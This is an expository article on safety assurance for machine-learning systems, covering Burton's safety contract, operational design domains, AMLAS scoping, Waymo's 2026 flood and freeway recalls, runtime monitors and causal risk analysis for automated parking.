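# Scope, causal structure and distribution assumptions in the assurance of machine learning systems

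## What an assurance argument claims and what it takes for granted

Assurance is the part of engineering that gives people good reason to trust a system before they depend on it. Makers of aircraft, trains and medical devices have long had to show why their products are safe enough to use, usually with a written argument supported by tests, analyses and inspections. Many such products now contain learned functions, which a computer fitted to data and that a programmer would once have written to a specification. Examples include a camera system that finds pedestrians in front of a car and a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images.

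Any argument that a learned system is safe needs premises about five things: what the system is and where it will operate, which variables matter, what causes what, how often different situations occur, and how to decide what caused a failure. Safety arguments for older kinds of system need these premises too, but learning makes several of them harder to establish.

The International Organization for Standardization revised the field's vocabulary in December 2025. Its *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim about what a system already does or has yet to do. In this vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within limits, with limits on the uncertainty too, for a given time and under stated conditions. An assurance argument links evidence and assumptions to the claim, and an assurance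 case is the auditable document that presents the argument and its evidence.

ISO also requires the argument in an assurance case to be sound, which in logic means that the conclusion follows from the premises and the premises are all true. Strictly, then, a document with flawless reasoning and one false assumption is not an assurance case. This definition is demanding because a reviewer at a desk can check the reasoning but not whether a list of driving conditions matches what drivers will meet.

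### A pedestrian detector and its case

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians can use a camera to supply images, a neural network to mark the pedestrians in them, and further software to decide whether to brake. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) works through an example of this kind of detector. The claim is roughly that, within a critical range, the detector finds each pedestrian in any sequence of N images reliably and precisely enough to avoid a collision. Engineers must specify the range, N and the permitted errors for their own car.

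The evidence might be the detector's results on a large set of labelled images and on images with added noise or fog, along with a record of where the images came from. To support the claim with this evidence, the engineers must also assume that the camera is clean and correctly mounted, that the car is on the kind of road they intended, that the labels are right, and that the test images resemble those the camera will capture in future use.

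*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete assurance case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. It claims safety only for driver assistance on rural roads in a simulator. Even for this narrow claim, the guidance that the developers followed prescribes 34 separate artefacts for that one component. The developers also stress that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle. This is consistent with the title because a safety claim applies only under its stated conditions.

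ISO distinguishes between assurance that the system as specified meets real needs and assurance that the system as built meets the specification. For the detector, the first requires showing that a detector with the specified error rates would prevent collisions, and the second requires showing that this particular network achieves those rates. Even if a team measures the network's error rates accurately, the rates in the requirement may be wrong.

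### Data in place of a specification

In conventional software, engineers break a requirement on the whole system into requirements on its modules, then trace each of these to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the trace in either direction and find the requirement behind any line of code. With a learned detector, the trace stops at the network, because no identifiable weight implements a requirement such as "find a person half hidden by a parked van".

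Data take the place of the missing detail. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify how a learned component should function, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that is, that an input between training examples should receive an answer between their labels. The Academies add that it is unclear how to write a requirement at the level of meaning, such as that an image contains a car.

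Training data, however, stand in for only part of the specification. Burton shows that engineers can refine a loose requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" by stating which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of concealment the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. But they cannot write down what a person looks like in a camera image. The labelled images supply that part, so it depends on the habits of the people who labelled them. If the annotators tended to skip people sitting on kerbs, then people on kerbs do not count as pedestrians, even though no engineer decided that.

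Safety engineers call the difference between what designers intend and what they have written down the semantic gap. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a definition from Bergenhem and colleagues (2015), in which the gap arises when the implicit and ambiguous intentions for a system are more diverse than its explicit specification. Burton and Herd attribute the gap to the unpredictability of the environment, the unpredictability of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a machine. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues, 2019) describes the same gap as the absence of the normal conditions for a complete specification.

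*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) illustrates the handing over of decisions with the example of driving from York to London. A human driver needs hardly any instructions, because people fill in the details of a partly defined goal as they go. The developer of an automated car must settle those details beforehand or leave them to a machine that lacks the driver's grasp of context. Perception raises a similar problem. Burton and Herd point out that "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon for a system that receives an image as pixel values, because it is on a different level from the pixels and not easily deduced from them. More images help only if somebody knew which ones to collect.

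The gap matters for safety because it allows harm even when nothing breaks. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with faults such as a dead sensor or a software bug, and it assumes that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022) covers the hazards that remain when every component works. Two of its terms are used throughout the field. An insufficiency is a weakness in the specification, or in the performance of the built system, that can lead to harm without a fault. A triggering condition is the specific condition of a scenario that activates the weakness.

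Suppose the training images contain few people in dark clothes at dusk. The network then has an insufficiency, and the car may drive for a year without anyone noticing it. One evening a man in a black coat steps off the pavement, and the network does not detect him, although no part of the car is broken. Dusk and the coat together are the triggering condition.

### The safety contract

Burton puts the claim for a learned system in the form of a contract:

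$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs, $M$ is the learned system, and $M(i)$ is its output for the input $i$. $A$ stands for the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the car, and $G$ for the guarantee. The formula means that for every input that satisfies the assumptions, the output must satisfy the guarantee. For the pedestrian detector, each input is a short sequence of images, because the guarantee concerns sequences. $A$ might require a working camera and a dry road in daylight. $G$ might require that every pedestrian in range be correctly detected in at least one image of the sequence.

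Because of the arrow, an input that violates $A$ cannot breach the contract, whatever the detector does with it. Engineers can therefore always make the contract easier to fulfil by narrowing $A$, but they must then also show that the car stays within the narrower conditions on the road.

Nobody can prove the contract for every image a camera might deliver, and realistic networks do make some errors. Burton therefore gives a second version, in which $P(i)$ is the probability that the input $i$ occurs in use, within the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work):

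$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

The denominator is the probability of admissible inputs, those that satisfy $A$. The numerator is the probability of admissible inputs on which the detector also meets its guarantee. Their ratio is therefore the probability that the detector meets its guarantee, given that the assumptions hold. This ratio must reach the acceptance criterion $AC$, the lowest tolerable probability. Engineering alone cannot determine that value, because ISO defines tolerable risk by what is accepted in a given context based on the current values of society.

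A toy calculation shows how much the result depends on the weights. Let $AC$ be 0.999 (far too lax for a real car, whose camera delivers a great many sequences an hour). Suppose the detector meets its guarantee on 99.99% of daytime sequences and 99% of night-time ones, with both day and night inside $A$. For a commuter's car with 5% of its sequences at night, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.9999 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.9994, and the detector passes. For a taxi with 30% at night, the rate is about 0.9969, and the same detector fails.

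An average can also hide failures within a group. A detector that missed every wheelchair user could still pass if wheelchair users were rare enough. Burton allows for guarantees that limit the number of successive errors or require equal error rates across classes of input. But the formula is applied to each input separately, so a requirement about groups needs a separate contract, with its own criterion, for each group.

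### Where the premises enter

The formula defines scope through $A$, which sets the conditions that count, and $M$, which sets what is under test. Burton's $M$ includes the post-processing that filters the network's outputs, so if the network misses a pedestrian in one frame and a later plausibility check corrects the miss, the system has not failed. The same miss may count as a failure if $M$ includes only the network.

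The assumptions $A$ also depend on the choice of variables. Inputs are arrays of pixels, but people write assumptions in words such as "dusk", "rain" and "partly hidden", and somebody has to choose those words. If nobody thought to name a condition, such as low sun on wet asphalt, a test plan cannot reflect whether it falls inside or outside the assumptions.

The distribution of the data enters through the weights $P(i)$. Burton says that nobody can ever characterise these weights perfectly for a system as complex as an automated car. Burton and Herd connect this with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. The probabilistic contract is a statement about risk, but the probabilities on a city street may be unknown. In practice engineers fall back on a measured failure rate,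 the number of failures divided by the number of admissible inputs tried. This rate counts every tested input equally, so it accounts for the weights only if the test set resembles actual use.

Causal relations enter in the step from evidence to cases that nobody has tested. Burton writes this step as an inference of its own:

$$\big(E_1(S_1, M) \geq VT_1 \;\wedge \dots \wedge\; E_n(S_n, M) \geq VT_n\big) \;\Rightarrow_{ind}\; 1 - \lambda \geq AC$$

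Each $E$ is a measurement, such as robustness to noise or the rate of missed pedestrians, on a sample $S$ of admissible inputs. Each $VT$ is a validation target, the score the measurement must reach, and $\lambda$ is the failure rate of the system. The subscript on the arrow marks the inference as inductive, so the conclusion can be false even if every measurement meets its target. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and sees the task of assurance as making the leap as small as possible.

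It could be smaller if there were reason to think that the measured property is related to failures on the road. Burton asks for a clear correlation between the two, which is probably too little. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. As long as the test bears also stand in snow, a high score appears to indicate a good classifier, but the system fails when a bear stands on grass. To expect the score to hold elsewhere, one needs to know what produced it, which is a causal question.

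When the detector fails a test, someone must attribute the failure to a cause to decide what to change. Burton's analysis of the pedestrian detector lists several causes of similar errors, each with its own remedy. If the network misses people because it is sensitive to slight changes in the image, the remedy is adversarial training, which means training on images altered to provoke mistakes. If it misses them because the training set had too few examples of some situations, the remedy is a better-balanced set. A team that picks the wrong cause may retrain the network and improve its test score without fixing the original weakness. The team will then wrongly report the weakness as fixed in the next version of the assurance case.

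### Two senses of "black box"

How firmly engineers can establish any of this depends on what they can see of the model. The term "black box" covers two situations. In the first, the people who must assure a model have no access to its internals. For example, a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may receive neither the weights nor the training images. It must then rely on the detector's pass rate on tests it chose itself, perhaps along with monitors that flag implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian moving faster than anyone can run. A clause in the purchase contract could give the carmaker access to both the weights and the images.

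In the other situation, the engineers have full access but still do not understand the system. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, note that models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, which makes them a black box in practice even to engineers who can read every number. Tools for looking inside a model, such as heat maps that mark the parts of an image that influenced an output, have not yet solved this problem. Burton thinks such tools can add confidence to other analyses but may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors. Access is still useful, since an engineer with the training set can at least count how many people in it wear dark coats.

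Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world in which automated cars operate, and would be there whatever the software. The probabilistic contract largely supports this, because $A$, $P$ and $AC$ do not depend on how $M$ was built. If a hand-written program replaced the network, the team would still have to say where the car will drive and how often it will meet a pedestrian at dusk. The inductive step, however, is harder to justify for a network. With hand-written code, the trace from requirement to line gives a reviewer some reason to expect that the program will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones, and with a network that reason is missing. Engineers cannot simply go back to hand-written code, since they turned to learning for tasks, like recognising a pedestrian, that nobody knew how to write down.

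## Defining the system and the conditions it may operate in

The scope of the safety contract depends on where the system $M$ ends and on where and when the assumptions $A$ allow it to operate. These two decisions are easy to confuse because changing either can make a false safety claim true.

### Where the system ends

For a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, the narrowest sensible system boundary includes only the trained model that labels what the sensors detect. A wider boundary adds the post-processing, and a still wider one includes the whole vehicle, with its path-planning software and brakes. The widest also includes the maps, the remote staff who help stuck cars, and the people who decide whether the fleet operates in a storm.

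On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and proceeded at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water then swept the car into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), which reported no injuries.

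Suppose Waymo's engineers had claimed that the car's perception software detects deep water on the road ahead. That claim would have been true on this occasion, but a claim that the car keeps out of deep water would have been false. Some later step, probably in the planning software, only slowed the car when it needed to stop, and Waymo did not explain why in the filing. Anyone who tested the perception software alone would have counted the event as a success.

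Widening the system boundary can also make a claim hold that would otherwise fail. If remote staff count as part of the system, a car that cannot get out of a puddle by itself may still meet a requirement to clear the road. But the engineers must then make assumptions about the staff. During a storm in San Francisco in November 2026, remote operators moved one stranded car into the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). A storm can also strand several cars at once, so a staff large enough for an ordinary day may be too small when the argument depends on it.

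### The operational design domain

The standard definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that supplies much of the vocabulary of automated driving. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. These conditions can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

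A domain covers the conditions that the developers designed for, so a car may cope well with snow outside its domain or badly with rain inside it. The domain also applies to a single feature rather than to the whole car, so the same car can have a motorway feature limited to dry daylight and a parking feature that works at night.

ISO 34503, a standard for describing these domains, sorts their attributes into a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions and the road surface. Environmental conditions include weather and light, and dynamic elements cover other traffic and the movement of the vehicle itself. It helps to keep the branches separate because, for example, heavy rain is an environmental condition and a flooded lane is a condition of the road surface, and either can occur without the other.

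OpenODD, from the standards body ASAM, is meant to make such descriptions readable by computers. A developer might write that rainfall must stay below 10 mm an hour on roads with a limit of at most 40 mph, and a program could then check whether a recorded drive or a simulated one meets the condition. This removes ambiguity, but a formal description can still omit the attribute that matters, and finding the right attributes means working back from hazards. (General-purpose chatbots mostly come with no such description at all.)

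### Scoping as the first stage of AMLAS

AMLAS, the guidance used in the SMIRK braking case, is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) put scoping first, before requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They do so because a safety claim has meaning only relative to the larger system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards.

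Scoping starts from the safety requirements on the whole system and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's function. Engineers use these to allocate safety requirements to the component. They write the component's requirements without mentioning machine learning, because the car needs the same performance from the component whatever technology it uses. They then write the top claim of the argument, that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment, and attach the descriptions as context. They also state the assumption that the earlier safety analysis identified the right requirements.

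Paterson and colleagues consider a camera system that must find stop signs. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and then how many signs a car will meet in that distance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one miss in 1,000 miles is tolerable. In a suburb where the car passes 500 stop signs in that distance, it may miss one in 500, but in a suburb where it passes 2,000, it may miss only one in 2,000. The requirement therefore changes with the description of the environment, even though the car and its software are the same.

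The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the next step is to determine how many of those frames the decision software needs, and at what distance. The example ends with requirements that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Nobody can tell whether a 1% limit on false reports is safe without knowing how the rest of the car uses the detections, which is why AMLAS requires a description of the system at the outset. At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just met the limit could report a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. If the decision software waits for three such frames in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance that any given three frames are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 108,000 frames an hour, the car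 would then brake for a phantom about once in nine hours. But errors in neighbouring frames are seldom independent. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, and the car may brake at that board every time it passes.

The weak point is the description of the environment. Paterson and colleagues hold that engineers can derive the right behaviour for a car only where the description of its domain is complete. Yet they concede that a complete description is particularly hard to give for open-world settings such as public roads, and that how to assure completeness is still a research question. The first stage, and the later stages that build on it, therefore depend on a completeness that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

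### Data inside and outside the domain

Aviation has a long tradition of stating operating limits. The main account for machine learning is *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues at Thales, Airbus, NASA's Ames centre and a consultancy. It starts from the operational domain of the whole aircraft, meaning all the foreseeable conditions in which the aircraft must work, and gives each layer of the design its own portion. It describes each portion by ranges of environmental parameters such as air temperature and operational parameters such as speed, and by the health of the system, for example whether it must still work after a sensor fails.

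One example is a learned function used during takeoff. The "ML constituent", which is the model together with the processing around it, must handle speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few data on takeoffs below sea level to train the model for them, so the model's own domain begins at 0 feet. When an aircraft takes off from a runway below sea level, the constituent must send the input to another function instead of the model. Because the model and the constituent have different limits, the boundary of the system is again a separate question from the limits on its use.

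Kaakai and colleagues sort the data that a model can meet in operation by how they lie relative to its domain.

| Category | Position relative to the model's domain | Takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner, with two parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
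| Outlier | Outside | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Outside, because the extremes cannot occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Inlier | Inside, but only because of a data error | An altitude of 20,000 ft that arrives as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

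The labels depend on the layer. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but an ordinary input for the constituent, whose domain extends lower. The labels also depend on whether the engineers defined the domain correctly. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so if the designers meant to include them, some of the "outliers" in service are inputs the function should have been built to handle. For this reason, Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to study outliers from service and widen the domain where necessary.

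Novelty is the most troublesome category. In the example, the designers described the domain by altitude and speed but left out air temperature. In warmer air, the same altitude and speed correspond to a different situation, and the model gives a response that would suit another one. A check against the listed parameters finds nothing wrong because they are all within range.

### The flood recall

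Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio event, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles that could drive without a person and used the company's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, which meant that on roads with higher speed limits they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they could not cross.

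The interim remedy narrowed the approved scope of operation without changing that behaviour. Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude further conditions with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. In NHTSA's form, the recalled product is the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20", though some news reports called the changes a software update. For the purposes of the recall, then, the same car counts as a different product once its approved scope is narrowed. On 11 May, NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

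Nine days later, more than four inches of rain fell on part of Atlanta in two hours, and an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater and got stuck. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*) that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect.

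The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) gives the account of a journalist who was riding in another of the cars. Her car got stuck in water three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Once it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Another time it took the lane with more water under a bridge while traffic in the next lane was getting through. She concluded that the car could not sense the water ahead. She may be right, but the San Antonio filing describes a car that detected water and kept going, and a passenger in the back seat cannot tell the two failures apart.

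Waymo then suspended service in six southern cities while its engineers were still working on software for flooded roads. In late November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) looked back on the recall and mentioned only the tighter weather constraints and additional software that Waymo had said it was working on. It is unclear whether the company has since finished a permanent fix.

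San Francisco's storm of 18 November produced a different sort of failure. Infobae reported that Waymo had followed the forecast for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five of those still out got stuck on flooded streets before the company stopped the service at about 11 a.m. Five days later, with more storms and very high tides expected, Waymo paused the service at 4 a.m., before the weather arrived.

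### What a forecast can and cannot exclude

A restriction of this kind relies on a prediction of whether flooding is likely in a district that afternoon, rather than on whether there is deep water in a particular lane. This creates a problem for the safety contract under either of two definitions of $A$. If $A$ requires that Waymo's weather controls report no raised flood risk, the flooded streets in Atlanta satisfied $A$, because no trigger had acted. The guarantee therefore applied, and the cars broke it. If $A$ instead requires that there be no impassable water in the lane, the streets violated $A$ and the contract formally held, but Waymo had no means of keeping its cars within the assumption. Under either definition, a car that meets unexpected water has to stop for it.

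A simple product shows how much work is left for the car. Let $r$ be the number of impassable floods a year that would lie in the fleet's path without any restriction, $m$ the share for which the restriction comes too late or not at all, and $f$ the share of those remaining floods that the cars enter. The number of entries is

$$R = r \times m \times f$$

As an invented example, if there are 100 floods a year, the controls miss 10% of them and the cars enter half of those, the fleet drives into five floods a year. Waymo could reduce that to one by forecasting floods better, so that the controls miss only 2%, or by improving the cars until they enter only 10% of the floods they meet. Better forecasting is probably harder to achieve than better cars in a place like Atlanta, where a drain can block and a road flood within minutes. $f$ may also be higher for these sudden floods, because they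 tend to come with rain heavy enough to degrade the sensors.

Weather-based controls cannot cover every flood, because a burst water main can flood a road on a clear day. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a burst main.

The storm in San Francisco was expected, so the missed share there reflects a judgement about how many cars to leave on the road. Lowering the threshold for stopping the service means fewer cars encounter floodwater, but it also leaves people without a taxi more often on days that turn out to be only wet. Engineers whose assurance case relies on such a limit should therefore state who sets the threshold, how long it takes to get cars off the road once the decision is made, and how often past floods arrived before the order to stop.

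### Safety by exclusion

Narrowing the domain can look like cheating because it can make a safety claim true without improving the system. For example, if a car drives into floods, its maker can forbid it to drive when floods are likely. At the extreme, a car that never drives satisfies every safety contract.

Safety engineers have long relied on excluding conditions in which a system is unsafe. An aircraft is considered acceptable even though it is unsafe outside its flight envelope. Keeping a car in a depot during a storm does prevent it from driving into a creek. Restrictions are also quick to impose. Waymo had its flood limits in place within a day.

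Waymo's restriction on freeway driving gave it time to make a repair, but it probably had too little evidence to justify lifting the restriction. After seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In mid-June it began installing software that recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards, and on 25 June it began returning to freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November California's motor-vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways over incidents that included driving into construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country and filed a new recall for cars that may enter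 closed lanes.

The objection still has some force when a company compares its record with that of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If the cars don't operate in the worst weather, a fair comparison must also leave out human driving in that weather. People may also still make the excluded trips by other means, as the stranded journalist in Atlanta did when she finished her journey on the same wet streets in a car with a human driver. Excluding such conditions makes the robotaxi safer, but it makes the city safer only if the people who would have used it stay at home or travel in a way that is no more dangerous.

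### Monitors for leaving the domain

Another complaint, that a description of the domain is useless unless the system can recognise the domain's limits and respond to them, is too strong. Before a car drives anywhere, engineers use the description to choose training images, plan tests and set requirements like those for the stop signs. Some limits also need hardly any recognition. If the domain covers only certain streets, the route planner can exclude all others, and if it covers only daylight, a dispatcher can keep the fleet in after dark.

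The complaint is right, however, about conditions that can change during a trip. The remedy is a monitor, a separate function that detects signs that the system has left its domain or is about to, and hands control to something safer. Kaakai and colleagues describe several places to put one. A monitor on the inputs can check whether any parameter is near or beyond its limit, or estimate statistically how unfamiliar an input is. Another can check whether the model's output falls within a plausible range. They suggest comparing independent sensors to catch inliers, such as a misread altitude, since two different instruments are unlikely to give the same wrong reading. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can block the input, replace the output or switch to an alternative function.

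A monitor must also act early enough. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second. If it takes a second to recognise a flood and decide to stop, then brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, it travels roughly 71 metres before stopping. At that speed, a monitor that always recognises deep water, but only from 40 metres away, would act too late unless the car braked much harder. Judging depth from a distance is also difficult, because a sheet of water can look shallow and hide a washed-out road.

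A more sensitive monitor makes the car stop more often for water it could have crossed, and stopping has its own risks. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that blocked intersections in the November storm, apparently because they could not or would not drive through the water. One stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to steer around it.

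Under SAE J3016, a car that drives itself without a human fallback must be able to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as standing at the side of the road. On the Atlanta journey, the journalist's car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. Pulling over is meant to protect a car outside its domain, but it also depends on certain conditions, including a dry place to stop, and a flood can cover the stopping places as well as the road. Engineers therefore have to state and test the conditions for the fallback as carefully as those for normal driving.

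A monitor cannot check a parameter that nobody thought to include. Kaakai and colleagues argue that novelty data may escape monitoring for this reason, since engineers would already have made the difference part of the domain if they could detect it in operation. The San Antonio car is a partial exception. Its software could detect the water, but detecting the water did not make the car stop, and until that day Waymo had not excluded the conditions that made such floods likely. If a sensor already registers a danger, engineers can add it to the domain and program the car to brake for it. Otherwise, they have to discover the missing variable some other way, preferably before it contributes to an accident.

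## Choosing the variables that matter

Conditions such as rain, fog and darkness are semantic variables, whose values mean something to a person. The detector receives raw variables, such as the brightness of each pixel or the strength of a radar echo. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about six million raw variables, and no single one represents rain.

An assurance argument needs both environmental variables, such as fog and rainfall, and the pixel values the detector receives. A dispatcher can keep a fleet off the road because of fog but not because one pixel is too bright, while the detector's errors depend on the pixels. The same rainfall may hardly affect an image at noon and fill it with glare at night. If "moderate rain" covers both cases, a good test result in moderate rain is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on the next wet drive. Engineers therefore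 need some reason to think that inputs with the same description are about equally hard for the detector.

A raw variable can also reveal the answer even if no description mentions it. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* tested networks that sort photographs of the retina into seven categories, one of them diabetic retinopathy. An audit found that the diabetic images came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, while all the others came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. A rule that used only the width was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images. A network could therefore score well by using traces of an image's origin, much as the system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow. No doctor's list of patient characteristics would have included image width.

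### From abilities to measurable attributes

One way to choose the variables is to start with what the system must do and ask what could stop it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a handover area and the car drives itself to a free space. The car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving. The study focuses on the object detector, a neural network that triggers emergency braking when it finds an obstacle too close.

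The method begins with an ability graph, a diagram that breaks each general ability into simpler ones and connects these to the conditions they depend on. The car's ability to detect an obstacle, for example, depends on the site layout, the weather, the sun's angle and the light. At this stage the conditions are only broad classes.

The engineers then take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden by other objects, and work out which events lead to it and which follow. For this collision to happen, a pedestrian must be in the car's path and the detector must miss them. Whether it misses them depends on rain, fog, snow, light and speed, among other things. The car must then fail to brake in time, which depends on its speed and on whether the ground is wet, snowy or sandy. An engineer who considered only the camera would probably have left out the condition of the ground.

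A fault tree arranges these events logically, with the hazard at the top and AND and OR gates showing which combinations of events can produce it. Engineers trace the causes of each event until they reach events that need no further breakdown, and the conditions attached to those events become the attributes of the operational design domain. A reviewer can then trace each attribute back to a hazard, but the tree contains only the events that someone thought of.

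Each attribute also needs a unit and thresholds. The study gives these for six:

| Attribute | Measured by | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lighting | Lux | 2: below 50, and 50 to 150 |
| Surrounding light | Lux | 5: from overcast night to "sunlight", which starts at about 107.5 |
| Rain | Centimetres per hour | 3: below 0.25, up to 0.77, and above |
| Fog | Visibility in metres | 5: with limits at 60, 244, 805 and 1,610 |
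| Snow | Visibility in kilometres | 3: below 0.5, up to 1, and above |
| Speed | Kilometres per hour | 3: below 31, up to 60, and above |

The attributes came from the hazard analysis, but the thresholds follow a general industry guide, and some suit a car park badly. A parking car rarely exceeds 30 km/h, so nearly all its driving falls in the lowest speed class, even though its braking distance at 30 km/h is about nine times that at 10 km/h. "Sunlight" covers everything from the light in a well-lit office to the midday sun, which is some 200 times brighter. Fog and snow are both graded by visibility, so a reading of 300 metres counts as both the third level of fog and heavy snow, and an instrument that measures only visibility cannot be used to distinguish them.

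A threshold from a guide may also lie far from the point where the detector starts to fail. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore refine the boundaries with a decision tree, an algorithm that looks for the thresholds that best separate two groups of examples, in this case simulated drives in conditions inside and outside the domain. The tree splits speed at 43.79 and 56.64 km/h, both within the table's middle class, and vehicle lighting at 60.48 and 107.18 lux, both within its upper class. If these splits are real, the table groups together conditions that the simulated car did not handle equally well.

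However, the published rules would need checking before anyone relied on them. Under one rule, with the lighting, fog and sun angle within certain limits, any speed above 43.79 km/h is outside the domain. Under another, with the same limits, speeds above 56.64 km/h are inside it if rainfall is no more than 1.84 cm an hour. A car at 58 km/h in drizzle is therefore both inside and outside the domain. In heavier rain at that speed, visibility up to about 2,615 metres is inside the domain and anything clearer is outside (assuming fog has the same unit as in the table), the reverse of what one would expect. This may be because the simulations contained few such cases, since a decision tree will fit accidental patterns in a small sample.

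### A confidence value while driving

The last step turns the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Each event in the fault tree becomes a variable in the network. For an AND gate, the method multiplies the probabilities of the causes, which is correct only if they are independent. Fog and poor light often occur together at dawn, so independence is doubtful here. Experts fill in the tables at first, and simulation results can later be used to update them.

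The network also includes variables for the training data, the model's uncertainty and the adequacy of the tests. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance estimate the model's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the neural network several times with random parts switched off and records how much its outputs vary. For the training data, they use the share of samples that show a relevant scenario. This measure is crude because 9,000 nearly identical foggy frames in a set of 10,000 would score 0.9 for fog.

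During a drive, the sensor readings $e$ fix some of the variables, and the car computes the probability of the quantity of interest $q$, such as adequate detection:

$$P(q \mid e) = \frac{P(q, e)}{P(e)}$$

As an invented example, suppose the probability of adequate detection in rain is 0.95 in good light and 0.80 in poor light, and a third of rainy drives take place in poor light. If the car registers rain but its light sensor has failed, the probability of adequate detection is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.80, or 0.90. If the light sensor recovers and reports poor light, the probability drops to 0.80, and the car could slow down in response.

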